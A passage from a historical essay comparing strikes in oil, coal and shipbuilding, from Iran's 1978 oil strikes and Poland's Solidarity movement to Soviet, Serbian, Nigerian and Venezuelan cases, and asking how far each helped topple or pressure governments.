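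Bazargan's success also made him a leading figure in the revolution. On 5 February, four days after returning to Iran, Khomeini named him prime minister of a rival government.

### Why the Shah fell

Jafari argues that the Shah survived months of mass demonstrations, but that the oil strikes then paralysed and split the state, opening the way for the February 1979 rising. The order of events fits this argument quite well. Exports stopped in the last week of December. By the end of the month Azhari had resigned, and the Shah had turned to Shapour Bakhtiar, a long-standing opponent, who agreed to form a government if the Shah went abroad.

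But the demonstrations also peaked in December. On the Shia holy days of the 10th and 11th, millions of people marched across the country, including more than 300,000 in Ahwaz. Soldiers had dispersed smaller crowds since January, but they could not disperse these without a massacre. Each march disrupted the government for only a day, whereas the strike cut fuel and income every day. But the strike depended on the marches. In November, when the oil workers had few links with other strikers, the army got them back to work in about three weeks. In December they had the bazaar's money, a national movement behind them and good reason to think the government would soon fall. Without that movement, the second strike would probably have ended like the first, with a pay rise and arrests.

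The Shah made things worse for himself by never choosing between force and compromise. On 6 November he installed a military government under General Azhari, and the same day he told the country on television that he had heard the message of its revolution. Azhari, who had a heart attack in December, told the American ambassador that the country was lost because the Shah could not make up his mind. The Shah had been under treatment for lymphoma since 1974, which he kept secret from his allies. The illness may have made him less decisive, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In August 1953, at 33 and in good health, he had fled to Rome when his first attempt to dismiss his prime minister failed.

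A more ruthless ruler could have kept the oil flowing for longer, since force raised output each time the army used it. But the effect weakened, from almost full output for more than a week in November to about a third in December. Soldiers could stand over the process workers at Abadan, but the plant also needed fitters, pipeline crews and tanker loaders. The army would have had to guard all of them every day while also policing the cities. Many strikers might still have gone back to work if the Shah had ordered killing on the scale of the 1932 massacre in El Salvador, and the strikes succeeded partly because he did not.

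American policy was confused rather than hostile. President Jimmy Carter repeated his support after Black Friday, which encouraged the Shah to carry on. Later the Shah complained that messages from Washington contradicted each other. On 9 November, when the first oil strike was near its height, the ambassador, William Sullivan, warned in a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable" that the Shah might not survive. Washington did not advise him to leave until early January, after oil exports had stopped. American doubts therefore look more like a response to the crisis than a cause of it, though they must have discouraged the Shah, who thought he could not manage without Washington.

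The army ended the monarchy's last government. Its soldiers had mostly obeyed orders against the oil workers throughout the autumn. But one officer in Ahwaz who was responsible for arresting strikers secretly belonged to the Fada'iyan, and he passed the group their names so that a member on a motorcycle could warn them first. By January conscripts were deserting in growing numbers. On the 16th the Shah, whom the officers had sworn to serve, left the country. General Robert Huyser, whom Carter had sent to Tehran, urged the officers to support Bakhtiar and to prepare to take over essential services, including oil. They had already tried to do this in November and December and knew how hard it was.

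On the night of 9 February, air force technicians at a Tehran base fought off an attack by the Shah's Imperial Guard. Guerrillas and civilians joined them and seized weapons. On 11 February the generals declared the army neutral and ordered their men back to barracks, and Bakhtiar's government fell that day. The oil workers took no direct part in the decisive fighting, and in that sense the military's defection was the final cause of the government's fall.

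Most of the officers' reasons for giving up, though, came from the preceding two months. Their commander had gone, the administration had stopped working, and Khomeini's committee was deciding where much of the country's fuel went. If the oil had kept flowing, the Shah might have stayed into the spring, and a loyal army with fuel and regular pay could have defended him against crowds for longer. The oil strikes therefore seem to have determined when he went and to have greatly weakened the government he left behind. They had much less influence on who replaced him, since leftists had led many of the strikes but Khomeini's followers took power.

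### After the revolution

Exports resumed in March 1979. By then the strikers had won much of what they had asked for in October. The Shah's political prisoners were free, SAVAK was gone and most of the foreign staff had left. Oil workers elected councils, known as *showras*, in the refineries, fields and offices, and the councils claimed a say in management.

Hassan Nazih, the first head of the oil company under the new government, found the workers' committees hard to deal with. His chief adviser complained in 1979 that discussions with them took up an "enormous amount of management time", according to MERIP, a magazine of Middle East research. A former energy adviser to the Shah's government thought real power lay in the southern fields and the refineries, and that the Tehran headquarters had little left. Khomeini's government dismissed Nazih that September on charges of treason, allegedly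 because he had failed to purge un-Islamic employees. His successor as Iran's top oil official, Ali Akbar Moinfar, got a nearly riotous reception at Abadan. For several weeks he could not safely enter his headquarters in Tehran.

In the spring of 1980, oil output was at most two million barrels a day, against an official target of 3.5 million. MERIP thought this was partly due to labour disputes, along with missing spare parts, sabotage and the absence of foreign technicians, but the government had made the figures secret and Iranian newspapers did not discuss the oil workers. The workers had split into Islamic, radical left and reformist camps. Two Islamist engineers in Ahwaz told the *Washington Post* that "Marxists" had held 35% of the seats on the strike committees in November 1978 and 15% after new elections in February 1979. The engineers were not neutral, but a decline is plausible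 because much of the strikers' money had come through the clergy.

Jafari dates the main repression of the councils to the year beginning in October 1979, when the government also purged the industry's staff. After Iraq invaded in September 1980, its shelling wrecked the Abadan refinery and drove away much of the city's population. Dissent in the oil industry now looked like helping the enemy. Many of the council members who clashed with the new managers were Islamists who had supported Khomeini and took his promises of workers' control seriously. By February 1982 the councils no longer mattered.

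The demands that circulated in Abadan in October 1978 included replacing the official unions with genuine ones. Independent unions never became legal, and the oil workers who have struck since 2021 have had to organise without them.

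## Poland's shipyard strikes and Solidarity, 1970 to 1989

In August 1980 workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, on Poland's Baltic coast, won legal independent unions, which Iran's oil workers had demanded two years earlier. The Gdańsk workers stayed inside the shipyard during their strike. In 1970 soldiers had shot workers who marched out of its gates.

### December 1970

On 12 December 1970, less than two weeks before Christmas, Poland's Communist leaders announced steep rises in the price of food and fuel, along with cuts in the price of radios, televisions and railway rails. On Monday 14 December some of the shipyard's workers refused to start work, and about 2,500 gathered outside the management building. The director could offer only bigger bonuses, so they marched to the party's provincial headquarters to find someone who could change the prices. Nobody there would give them a definite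 answer. By evening the crowd was fighting riot police, and the headquarters was on fire.

Abryszeński's *December 1970* quotes Zenon Kliszko, a member of the party's ruling Politburo, telling officials in Gdańsk that one doesn't talk to counter-revolution, one shoots at it. On 16 December, several hundred young workers tried to leave the shipyard for another march, and soldiers at the gates fired on them, killing two.

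In neighbouring Gdynia, officials had signed an agreement with a city strike committee on the 15th. That night police beat and arrested the committee's members, only seven hours after they had formed it. The next evening a party leader asked people on television to go back to work. Those who did so arrived by train on the morning of the 17th and found soldiers blocking the way to the shipyard. More trains pulled in behind them, the new arrivals pushed forward, and the soldiers opened fire. Eighteen people died in Gdynia that day and 16 in Szczecin, the other big port. The official death toll for the week is 45.

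The army had obeyed, with 27,000 soldiers and 550 tanks in action on the coast, according to *A rebellion or an uprising?* (2020) by the Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), a Polish state body that studies and prosecutes Communist-era crimes. But the killings led the Central Committee to replace the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, with Edward Gierek on 20 December. Gierek blamed the old leadership and kept the higher prices. His government withdrew the increases on 1 March 1971, after another wave of strikes.

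Marching into the city in 1970 had exposed the strikers to gunfire, and the burning buildings had given the government a reason to call them hooligans. If they stayed inside the shipyards, they could control who came in, and the army would have to storm a large industrial site to reach them. Bogdan Borusewicz, who planned the 1980 strike, said that staying in the yards let the workers meet any attack on home ground (Gwozdz-Pallokat 2020, *Solidarnosc movement born of 1970 protests*). The workers had also learned to fear being identified. In August 1980 a photographer saw shipyard workers scraping the numbers off their helmets, because the authorities had used those numbers to trace strikers in 1970.

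Army morale hit an all-time low after the shootings, according to *Polish Peculiarities?*, a study of the army's loyalty (Coughlan, 1999). Coughlan thinks that by 1976 the generals could make the party find other ways of dealing with protest. That year the government raised prices again, and police put down strikes in Radom and at the Ursus tractor works near Warsaw. Intellectuals then founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to help the victims. Activists in Gdańsk set up a small illegal union in 1978.

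### The strike that nearly ended after two days

On 1 July 1980 the government raised meat prices, and more than 80,000 people went on strike that month. Managers settled the strikes one at a time by raising pay. Sometimes they raised it only for the department that had stopped work, and other departments then struck to get the same.

On 7 August the Lenin Shipyard dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator who had worked there since 1950 and was five months from retirement. She and Borusewicz both belonged to the illegal union. He planned a strike to get her reinstated and told only four people the date. At dawn on 14 August three young workers took leaflets and posters into the yard. One of them, Jerzy Borowczak, set off with about 30 people and told everyone he passed that other departments had already stopped. In KARTA Center's *The Days of Solidarity*, a collection of eyewitness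 accounts and party records, he recalls that he didn't know whether this was true, but then turned a corner and saw a cheering crowd coming from one of those departments.

The director climbed onto a digger to address the workers. Lech Wałęsa, an electrician the shipyard had sacked in 1976, had got in over the wall. He climbed up behind the director and declared an occupation strike. The strikers made the director send his car to fetch Walentynowicz.

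The strikers wanted both dismissed workers reinstated, a pay rise of 2,000 zlotys a month, a monument to the dead of 1970 and a promise of no reprisals. Some also wanted free trade unions. Other shipyards, the ports and the city's transport workers joined the strike the next day, and the authorities cut the telephone lines between the coast and the rest of Poland.

On 16 August the director agreed to the reinstatements, a rise of 1,500 zlotys and a plaque for the dead. Wałęsa announced over the loudspeakers that the strike was over. Henryka Krzywonos, from the city transport company, ran into the room shouting that he had sold the others out. She said that without the shipyard, the authorities would crush the smaller workplaces like insects. Wałęsa changed his mind and called for a strike in solidarity with them, but the director had already switched off the loudspeakers. Walentynowicz, the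 nurse Alina Pienkowska and Ewa Ossowska ran to the gates to turn people back.

Most went home anyway, and only about 500 people stayed that night in a shipyard that employed many thousands. The police could probably have cleared it. On Monday, when the rest returned, some of the strikers jeered at them and hit them with rolled-up newspapers. Borusewicz stopped this. He feared that the returning workers might start work and break the strike, but he had the gates opened, and they rejoined it.

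### One committee for hundreds of workplaces

On the night of 16 August, delegates from the striking workplaces formed the Inter-Enterprise Strike Committee (MKS), with Wałęsa as chairman. Each workplace sent two delegates. Madaj and Majchrzak count 28 founding members in *Strike!*, a board game that comes with a history of the events, while KARTA Center counts 21.

| Date in August 1980 | Enterprises in the Gdańsk MKS |
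|---|---|
| Night of the 16th | 21 or 28 |
| 18th, 9.30 a.m. | 40 |
| 18th, end of the day | 156 |
| 19th | 250 |
| 20th | 304 |
| 28th | Over 600 |

The interior ministry estimated that about 700,000 people in 750 enterprises went on strike across Poland in August. Strikers claimed in a leaflet of 18 August that 2,000 enterprises were on strike in the Gdańsk area alone, which must be a great exaggeration.

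The MKS drew up 21 demands. Borusewicz put free trade unions first because without them the strikers could not rely on any of the other promises. Next came the right to strike, free speech and the release of political prisoners. Most of the others were about daily life, such as meat rationing, nursery places, shorter waiting lists for flats and free Saturdays. The twelfth called for abolishing the special shops and allowances of the police and party officials. During the night, one delegate had added a demand for free parliamentary elections. Borusewicz crossed it out in the morning and changed the demand to end censorship into one to limit it, to avoid giving the Soviet Union a pretext for invading.

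Stopping a shipyard is less disruptive than stopping a refinery or a power station. If a shipyard stops for a month, some ships are late and the state loses export earnings, but the lights stay on and the army can still move, so the government did not need a replacement crew. On 17 August the MKS recommended that the city's public services work normally, which gave up some of its members' power to disrupt the city. Its leverage came mainly from organisation, because a government that could have satisfied or frightened any one workplace had to deal with a single committee that spoke for hundreds of them.

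The government therefore tried to split the MKS. A deputy prime minister, Tadeusz Pyka, opened separate talks with 17 enterprises, some of which distrusted the MKS because of its links with KOR. According to a journalist's satirical summary, Pyka promised 60 tons of meat, then asked his minister when it would arrive and was told there wouldn't be any. The talks collapsed on 20 August, and the 17 enterprises joined the MKS. Pyka's successor, Mieczysław Jagielski, at first also tried to negotiate with each workplace separately. On 22 August he signed a receipt for the 21 demands, which the European Solidarity Centre, a museum in Gdańsk, treats as the moment the government recognised the MKS.

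### Why the government signed

Talks began in the shipyard on 23 August, and Jagielski soon accepted most of the economic demands but resisted independent unions. On the 26th the interior ministry proposed using force, but the Politburo rejected this because the strikes had spread too far. The country's largest steelworks, near Kraków, stopped work the same day. By the 29th the strike had reached Upper Silesia, the coalfield that fuelled most of Poland's power stations. Only 11 days earlier, party officials there had quoted a miner as saying it was time to stop the troublemakers.

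At a Politburo meeting on the 29th, a member raised the possibility of a state of emergency. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the defence minister, answered that the constitution provided only for martial law, and asked how anyone could enforce it "when the whole country is immobile". He warned against giving orders that people could not carry out. His concern seems to have been a shortage of troops more than the restraint that Coughlan sees in his remarks. In 1970 the army had mobilised about 61,000 soldiers to deal with a few coastal cities. Spread across 750 enterprises, the same number would have been about 80 soldiers at each.

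On 31 August Wałęsa and Jagielski signed the Gdańsk Agreement. The government accepted independent unions and the right to strike, promised a law to limit censorship and agreed to reinstate people sacked after the strikes of 1970 and 1976. The strikers recognised the party's "leading role" and Poland's alliances, and said the new unions would not act as a political party. The government also agreed to free the opposition activists whom the police had arrested during the strike, which had been the last obstacle to the agreement.

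The mines probably mattered more to this result than Wałęsa's fame suggests. A long coal strike with winter approaching would have threatened the power supply, which a shipyard strike could not do. But the Silesian miners came out two weeks into the Gdańsk strike, in support of demands written there. That strike had survived only because a few hundred people stayed in the shipyard on a Saturday night.

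On 17 September delegates from across the country founded a single national union, Solidarity. It soon had almost 10 million members, about 80% of the workforce.

### How the army prepared for martial law

The Communist leaders had never meant the concession to last. The police drew up their first lists of people to detain in October 1980, and planning for martial law was under way that same autumn.

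Poland's leaders could not be sure of the soldiers. In September 1980 the army surveyed 2,500 officers and conscripts, and about 62% thought independent unions were justifiable. Only 11% said that strikes could never be justified. An army survey is unlikely to have exaggerated sympathy for the strikers. During 1981 many officers lost patience with both Solidarity and the party. According to Coughlan, the officers were sure their men would defend any place assigned to them, but nobody was sure how the soldiers would respond to an order to attack.

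The CIA's *Measures Taken to Ensure the Reliability of Polish Conscripts* (1982) gives a former Polish staff officer's account of how the generals tried to keep conscripts reliable. From the spring of 1981, army units that were meant to act against Solidarity in their own area took new recruits only from elsewhere. In October the army kept conscripts due for release and postponed the next intake. It therefore relied on men drafted before Solidarity existed instead of recruits who had spent a year among its members. Some priests had been asking young men to swear never to use weapons against workers. The official reason for the delay was that the country needed experienced soldiers to prepare for winter.

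That autumn the army also sent small teams into villages, cities and large factories to help with heating and supplies. The teams gave the army a good view of the workplaces it would soon have to control. The government's pollsters reported that support for Solidarity had fallen from 74% in September to 58% in late November. People may not have answered such polls honestly, but in the view of IPN (2006), the results influenced the decision to act.

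### December 1981

Shortly before midnight on Saturday 12 December, police and soldiers took over the broadcasting stations and cut every telephone line in the country, including those of the ambulance service. They detained more than 3,000 people that night, among them nearly all of Solidarity's national leaders. Chwastek, Duber and Miwa-Młot write in *Martial Law 1981-1983* that 70,000 soldiers and 30,000 police were on the streets in the first hours. The historian Kozłowski gives higher figures of 80,000 soldiers and over 60,000 police and secret police.

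Solidarity had planned to answer martial law with a general strike. But martial law began on a Sunday, when most people were at home, and by Monday workers could not telephone other factories or learn from the radio whether they had stopped work. The government put important plants under military commissars, and workers who refused orders there faced military courts. Workers still occupied more than 200 workplaces, far fewer than in August 1980, and no single committee represented them.

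The government could then deal with the strikes one at a time. It used force against 40 of them, including the one at the Lenin Shipyard, where the security forces broke down the gate on 16 December. The ZOMO, the riot police, did most of the fighting while conscripts surrounded the sites and drove the tanks, so few ordinary soldiers had to decide whether to attack a Polish worker at close quarters.

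On the first night of martial law, police broke down the door of Jan Ludwiczak, the Solidarity chairman at the Wujek coal mine in Katowice, and took him away. About 3,000 miners occupied the mine and demanded his release. On 15 December police shot and wounded four miners at another pit, Manifest Lipcowy in Jastrzębie. That evening the district defence committee decided to use force at Wujek as well.

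It sent 1,471 police, 760 soldiers, 22 tanks and 44 other armoured vehicles, according to IPN's *The 40th anniversary of the pacification of the "Wujek" coal mine* (2021). The miners had metal bars and barricades. On the morning of the 16th the police used water cannon and gas, and tanks broke through the wall. At about 12.30 a special ZOMO platoon with machine guns went in and opened fire. Six miners died at the mine and three later in hospital. The strike ended that day.

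IPN calls the massacre premeditated, citing the plan of attack and the wounds to the head, chest and abdomen. But according to a security service log quoted in IPN's *The 44th anniversary of the pacification of the 'Wujek' coal mine*, an officer asked whether he could open fire, his superior told him to wait for an order, and the shooting started immediately afterwards. If the log is accurate, the platoon may have fired without permission, though the authorities had still sent armed men who were willing to shoot.

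The last occupation, underground at the Piast mine, ended on 28 December. The Wujek strike shows that a mine's importance to the economy does little to protect its strikers when the police are willing to shoot and the other mines are working. But Jaruzelski needed more than 2,200 men to break that one strike. Sending as many to each of the 750 enterprises that struck in August 1980 would have taken about 1.7 million, far more than the army and police had. Even reliable troops and police could break the strikes only because the arrests and cut telephone lines had first limited how many there were.

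Almost no units refused to act. Some judges refused to sentence defendants in political cases, and a few dozen prosecutors refused to use the summary procedure, but this did not slow the operation much. The careful handling of conscripts had worked, though a government using machines that reliably carried out orders would hardly have needed it.

### The strikes of 1988

Martial law ended the strikes but did not improve the economy. According to official figures, output fell by 5.5% in 1982 and prices doubled. The United States imposed sanctions. Solidarity survived underground, but few people joined the strike it called in November 1982, and the government formally lifted martial law the following July.

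By 1988 Poland owed foreign lenders nearly $40 billion and could not keep up the payments. In November 1987 the government had asked voters to approve an economic reform that included higher prices, but had failed to get the majority it needed. It raised food prices anyway in February 1988.

Bus and tram crews in Bydgoszcz struck in late April, followed by workers at the steelworks near Kraków and the Lenin Shipyard. The police were still obeying orders, and in early May they stormed the steelworks while the bishops' envoys were trying to arrange talks. The shipyard strikers left a few days later without a deal.

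On 15 August 1988 miners at Manifest Lipcowy, where police had shot four men in 1981, went on strike. Between 4,000 and 5,000 of the mine's 8,000 miners took part at first, and their demands included the legalisation of Solidarity, according to Encyklopedia Solidarności's *Kalendarium sierpień 1988*. At least eight other mines joined, and then the Lenin Shipyard went on strike again. Many of the strikers were too young to have belonged to Solidarity in 1980. In *What led to the Round Table Talks?*, Kenney says the Communists realised they could not end these strikes by themselves and that using force could be "really messy".

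But the strikes were already weakening when the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, proposed talks on 26 August. A witness recorded by Web of Stories, an oral history archive, remembers that only one Silesian mine was still on strike, and has never understood why Kiszczak made the offer then. Coal stocks had not run out, and the government could probably have waited another week or two.

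Kiszczak was probably worried about another wave of strikes. There had been two in four months, and the second had started among miners whom nobody in the government had expected to strike. Breaking a third by force would have invited new sanctions just when Poland needed credit, and the government would still have had to raise prices again. Its leaders knew from 1981 that they could suppress strikes and be no better off.

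Wałęsa could also help the government by ending strikes. He met Kiszczak on 31 August, and the next day he and the bishops persuaded the strikers to leave the shipyard, as Encyklopedia Solidarności's *Kalendarium wrzesień 1988* records. The miners at Manifest Lipcowy agreed to stop only after he had argued with them for ten hours on 2 September. Few people in Poland could have done this, so the government, which feared young strikers with no leaders, had good reason to want him as a partner.

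### The Round Table and the election

The Round Table talks began in Warsaw in February 1989, after months of delay, and ended on 5 April. The government agreed to legalise Solidarity and hold elections in June. Candidates would compete freely for every seat in a new Senate but for only 35% of those in the lower house, which should have left the Communists and their allies in control. Solidarity won every lower house seat it could contest and 99 of the Senate's 100. In August two small parties that had always voted with the Communists changed sides. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who had advised the strikers in the shipyard in 1980, became prime minister. Jaruzelski was now president, and Communist generals still ran the army and the police.

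The strikes of 1988 only partly explain the Communists' loss of power. Voters and the two small parties removed them from government, which no strike had done, and the Communists had agreed to the election because they expected to keep their majority. Debt and economic failure better explain why they wanted a deal. But the economy had been doing badly since the late 1970s, and for most of that time the government had responded by borrowing, raising prices and arresting people. The summer strikes made another price rise look dangerous, and they probably explain why Kiszczak made his offer when he did.

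The Church made a settlement easier to reach. Pope John Paul II's visit in 1979 had brought millions of Poles together outside the party's control, and in 1980 and 1988 priests and bishops talked to both sides. They usually counselled restraint, which helped the government as often as it helped the strikers. The Church probably could not have forced negotiations without a strike.

Soviet policy is the most serious rival explanation. The introduction to KARTA Center's collection quotes a Soviet leader telling colleagues on 10 December 1981 that they would not send troops to Poland, even if Solidarity took over. But Poles did not know that, and fear of an invasion had restrained the strikers and helped the generals justify martial law. From 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev made it increasingly clear that the Polish Communists would have to solve their own problems, and he approved of the Round Table.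 Hungary's Communists also agreed to free elections in 1989, without having faced comparable strikes, so the change in Soviet policy may have been enough to make Poland's Communists negotiate eventually. But the governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia refused to bargain until huge crowds filled their streets that autumn, despite the same change in Soviet policy. The strikes therefore help explain why Poland's Communists gave way months earlier, and why they had to negotiate with Solidarity. If the Soviet Union had still been threatening to invade, the August strikes would probably have ended as the steelworks strike did in May.

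## Coal and oil strikes from the Soviet Union to Venezuela, 1989 to 2003

On 10 July 1989, five weeks after Solidarity won Poland's election, coal miners in the Siberian town of Mezhdurechensk stopped work. Within a week the strike had closed 158 mines in the surrounding Kuzbass coalfield and was spreading to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the Arctic. *The Soviet Miners' Strike, July 1989* (Friedgut and Siegelbaum, 1990) puts the number of strikers at about 500,000, roughly half the industry's workforce.

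### Soviet miners, 1989 and 1991

Miners came out of the pits black with coal dust, and their soap ration was 200 grams a month. In Donetsk, the centre of the Ukrainian coalfield, they asked for 800 grams. They agreed a list of 47 demands with the government there, including better pay, housing and pensions. The first demand was self-management for the mines, without the coal ministry in Moscow.

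The authorities considered bringing in strikebreakers but dropped the idea for fear of "undesirable incidents". Instead, the coal minister signed a deal in Siberia on 13 July that included $80 million in pay rises. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Miners End Strike With Unprecedented Gains* (1989) reported that the strike was over, but other towns had already walked out and wanted a promise from someone more senior. The Donetsk miners sent young veterans of the Afghan war to Moscow with their negotiators to make sure nobody betrayed them, and officially ended their strike only when the prime minister had signed a timetable for meeting their demands.

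The strikers saw themselves as defending perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme, against local officials who were blocking it. About a third of Donetsk's mine directors lost their jobs in the weeks after the strike. In October parliament banned strikes in mining and on the railways. Shortages and inflation then eroded much of what the miners had won, and more of them concluded that they could not change their industry without changing the government.

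Soviet miners struck again in March 1991. About 140 mines closed within two weeks, and the main demand was now Gorbachev's resignation, according to *Miners' Hopes Deferred* (Siegelbaum, 1991). The strikers' most powerful ally was Boris Yeltsin, leader of Russia, the largest of the 15 Soviet republics. He met a delegation from the Kuzbass on 11 March and told them he needed their support very much.

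Clarke, Fairbrother and Borisov (1995) trace the Kuzbass strike almost day by day in *The Workers' Movement in Russia*. Only 29 enterprises stopped work on 4 March, and most soon went back. Then the Soviet prime minister went on television to discuss price rises, and by 18 April the strikers claimed that 99 enterprises were out. They ignored a new strike ban that Gorbachev pushed through parliament on 26 March, and they turned down an offer to double their pay.

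The strike put less pressure on the economy than these numbers suggest. The regional strike council decided at the start to keep supplying coal to plants that could not safely shut down, and in May it still had not stopped all deliveries. Steelworkers did not join. Many strikers stayed at home or worked on their garden plots, and by late April some had no money for food.

On 25 April the strikers learned that Yeltsin and eight other republican leaders had signed an agreement with Gorbachev that called for an end to the strike. One Kuzbass leader said Yeltsin had betrayed them. Yeltsin flew to the coalfield four days later and promised to put the mines under Russian control and raise pay two and a half times. The authorities signed the transfer order on 5 May, and the strikers suspended their action from the 10th. To continue, they would have had to cut off coal deliveries, and they feared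 the army would then step in.

The strike helped move power from the Soviet government to the republics, because the republics took over mines that Moscow had owned. It also showed that Gorbachev could neither buy off half a coalfield nor order it back to work, while the miners there would listen to Yeltsin. But Russia had declared its sovereignty in June 1990, before the strike, and Yeltsin was already Gorbachev's main rival. Clarke and his co-authors seem right to conclude that the miners were decisive only as allies of one side in a struggle within the ruling elite. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, 41 Kuzbass mines stopped work at least partly, but the coup collapsed within three days mainly because soldiers and security men would not attack the Russian parliament. The Soviet Union broke up that December.

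The miners gained little from the new governments. Siegelbaum's *The Miners' Strike of 1991* records that Ukrainian miners voted overwhelmingly for independence, but that one activist soon complained that "The Center has just moved from Moscow to Kiev".

### Serbia, October 2000

Slobodan Milošević, president of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), lost an election to Vojislav Koštunica on 24 September 2000. The electoral commission denied Koštunica outright victory and ordered a second round. On 29 September miners at Kolubara, a huge opencast mine 40 miles south of Belgrade, went on strike to make Milošević accept the result. Reports of their number range from 4,000 to 7,500.

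Kolubara's coal fed a power station that produced almost half of Serbia's electricity, according to Kurtz's *Otpor and the Struggle for Democracy in Serbia (1998-2000)* (2018). IWPR, which trains and publishes local journalists, reported that the station's output had halved by 3 October. Serbia had therefore lost nearly a quarter of its supply in four days, and several cities had power cuts. The opposition's general strike, which began on 2 October, was at first much less effective.

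The government had defeated Kolubara's miners in a strike in the 1990s. The mine's director drew up dismissal notices for ten union members and put 4,500 miners under compulsory work orders. The miners voted narrowly to suspend the strike, and electricity returned within hours. In October 2000 the army's chief of staff, General Nebojša Pavković, arrived in the middle of the night with military police and appealed to the strikers to return to work, but they refused.

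On 4 October police moved in to take control of the mine. Thousands of people came from nearby towns and Belgrade to support the strikers and pushed through the police lines. Crawshaw (2000) describes a confrontation that ended without a shot in his report from the mine, *The fearless strikers who finally turned the tide*. Even if the police had held the site, Milošević would have needed people to run the excavators. The head of opencast mining at Kolubara had already resigned in support of the strikers.

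The evidence of police refusals is patchy. The Irish Times' *Serbian miners turn against Milosevic* mentions unofficial reports that a local police chief had refused management's request to act against the strikers. Times Higher Education (2000) reports that in Belgrade some officers marched with students while others blocked their way to Milošević's residence, and that soldiers and police stopped miners from joining a student meeting. The police at the mine were outnumbered and did not fire, perhaps because they sympathised with the crowd or because nobody was willing to give the order.

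The next day hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Crowds stormed the parliament and the state television building, and the police gave way after firing tear gas. By several accounts, the commander of a feared special police unit had promised opposition leader Zoran Đinđić the night before that his men would not intervene. Milošević conceded defeat on 6 October.

The opposition had already called its supporters to Belgrade for the 5th, so Milošević would probably have faced that crowd without the strike. He had also lost an election, which gave police officers another president to obey. The power cuts were too brief to bring down a government, and the miners' main contribution was probably to test the police in public. By the morning of the 5th, both the police in Belgrade and the people setting out for the capital had heard that the police had backed down at Kolubara.

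### Nigeria, 1994

Nigeria's oil workers also struck, without success, in support of Moshood Abiola, a wealthy businessman who had apparently won the presidential election of June 1993. The army annulled the vote, and General Sani Abacha seized power that November. When Abiola declared himself president in June 1994, the government charged him with treason.

On 4 July the blue-collar oil union, Nupeng, went on strike to demand Abiola's release and an end to military rule. Pengassan, the senior staff union, joined about a week later. Petrol ran short almost at once. Managers at the Warri refinery walked out, shutting it down, and Lagos had blackouts and water cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nigerian Strike Spreads, Crippling Oil Production*.

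Exports held up much better. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1995* (1995) found no effect on them at first, though by August the strike had seriously cut export earnings. The closure of the country's refineries may explain the delay. Nigeria normally produced about two million barrels a day, of which it exported 1.6 million and kept 400,000 for use at home. Multinational Monitor (1995) reports that the strike shut the refineries and cut crude production by 20%, or about 400,000 barrels a day. The crude that the refineries would have used could be exported instead, so the lost production need not have reduced exports. The government also conserved cash by ceasing to pay its share of the costs of its joint ventures with foreign oil companies, and came to owe Shell more than $800 million.

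So the strike hurt the public before it hurt the treasury. Iran's strikers had tried to do the reverse in October 1978 by pumping oil for Iranians and stopping exports. Support was also uneven. Most of the other strikes took place in the south-west, Abiola's home region, and the national labour federation called a general strike on 3 August but ended it the next day.

Abacha tried bribes, threats and arrests. In mid-August he dismissed the leaders of both oil unions and the labour federation and appointed administrators to run them. The military seized the unions' offices, bank accounts and dues-collection system. State security agents arrested Nupeng's general secretary, Frank Kokori, on 20 August, and other leaders went into hiding. The strike was already crumbling. On 4 September the sacked leaders suspended it "in the interest of the suffering masses of Nigeria", the Oil & Gas Journal's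 *Nigeria's Workers Call End to 2 Month Strike* reported.

The oil workers had the same position in September as in July, but they no longer had a union that could pay them or speak for them. The soldiers and police had obeyed Abacha throughout, and he stayed in power until he died in June 1998.

### How Venezuela's oil stopped

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, won Venezuela's presidency in 1998. The state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), provided about half of the government's revenue. Chávez wanted to control it more closely than earlier presidents had, but its managers resisted. In April 2002 a dispute over PDVSA's board grew into a general strike and a huge march, at which people were shot dead. Military officers removed Chávez, but loyal troops and crowds of supporters brought him back within two days.

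On 2 December 2002 the main business federation and the main union confederation began another general strike to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold early elections. The strike was flagging until the fourth day, when oil workers joined in growing numbers, from office executives to tanker captains, according to Reuters' *Venezuela*. Many strikers expected to win quickly. In Caracas Chronicles' *2003* (2017), a memoir, one participant recalls thinking that if a couple of days had been enough in April, a strike by the whole oil industry could hardly fail.

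Office staff and tanker crews were the first to stop Venezuela's oil. At Paraguaná, the country's largest refinery complex, loading halted because the staff who issued the loading instructions were absent, according to MEES's *PDVSA Declares Force Majeure As General Strike Hits Crude And Products Shipments* (2002). Tanker crews dropped anchor. The *Pilín León*, carrying petrol, sat in the Lake Maracaibo shipping channel until the government put a new crew aboard about two weeks later. With no tankers loading, the storage tanks filled up and the fields had to stop pumping, according to *Energy Security* (2006), a study by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

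It is unclear how many of PDVSA's roughly 40,000 employees took part. Fox News' *Most Venezuelan oil workers abandon strike return to work* gives about 35,000, while GAO says nearly half. CorpWatch's *Venezuela* describes a core of some 5,000 managers and executives. Some people may have stayed at home because they had no work to do once the tanks were full, and the government called the whole stoppage a lockout. Anyone who was idle but did not support the strike could help to end it.

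The managers knew they needed the manual workers. Caracas Chronicles later reported that blue-collar speakers got the loudest cheers at opposition meetings, because the mostly middle-class audience took them as a sign that ordinary people were changing sides. In late January, PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez, said that 75% of the oil workers but only 50% of the administrators had returned to work. He had reason to exaggerate both figures, but the gap between them is plausible because managers had led the strike.

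The two sides also fought over PDVSA's computers. Intesa, a company part-owned by the American contractor SAIC, ran most of them, and many of its staff joined the strike. The government said that strikers had locked it out of the systems and sabotaged plant remotely. Dismissed employees told GAO that there had been no sabotage. BNamericas' *Minister* reports that José Toro Hardy, a former PDVSA executive, said the strikers had handed over undamaged plant and untrained people had broken it while trying to restart it. Both sabotage and faulty restarts may have caused damage. But the strikers could cause trouble without sabotage, since passwords and records are of limited use without people who know the system. Some experts told GAO that after the strike PDVSA could not issue invoices for contractors' services.

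### The restart

In December the government sent soldiers to take over production and export terminals, but MEED's *Oil price goes Caracas*, a trade press report, judged these attempts largely fruitless. The Shah had much the same experience with navy technicians in 1978, but Chávez's government lasted long enough to find better replacements.

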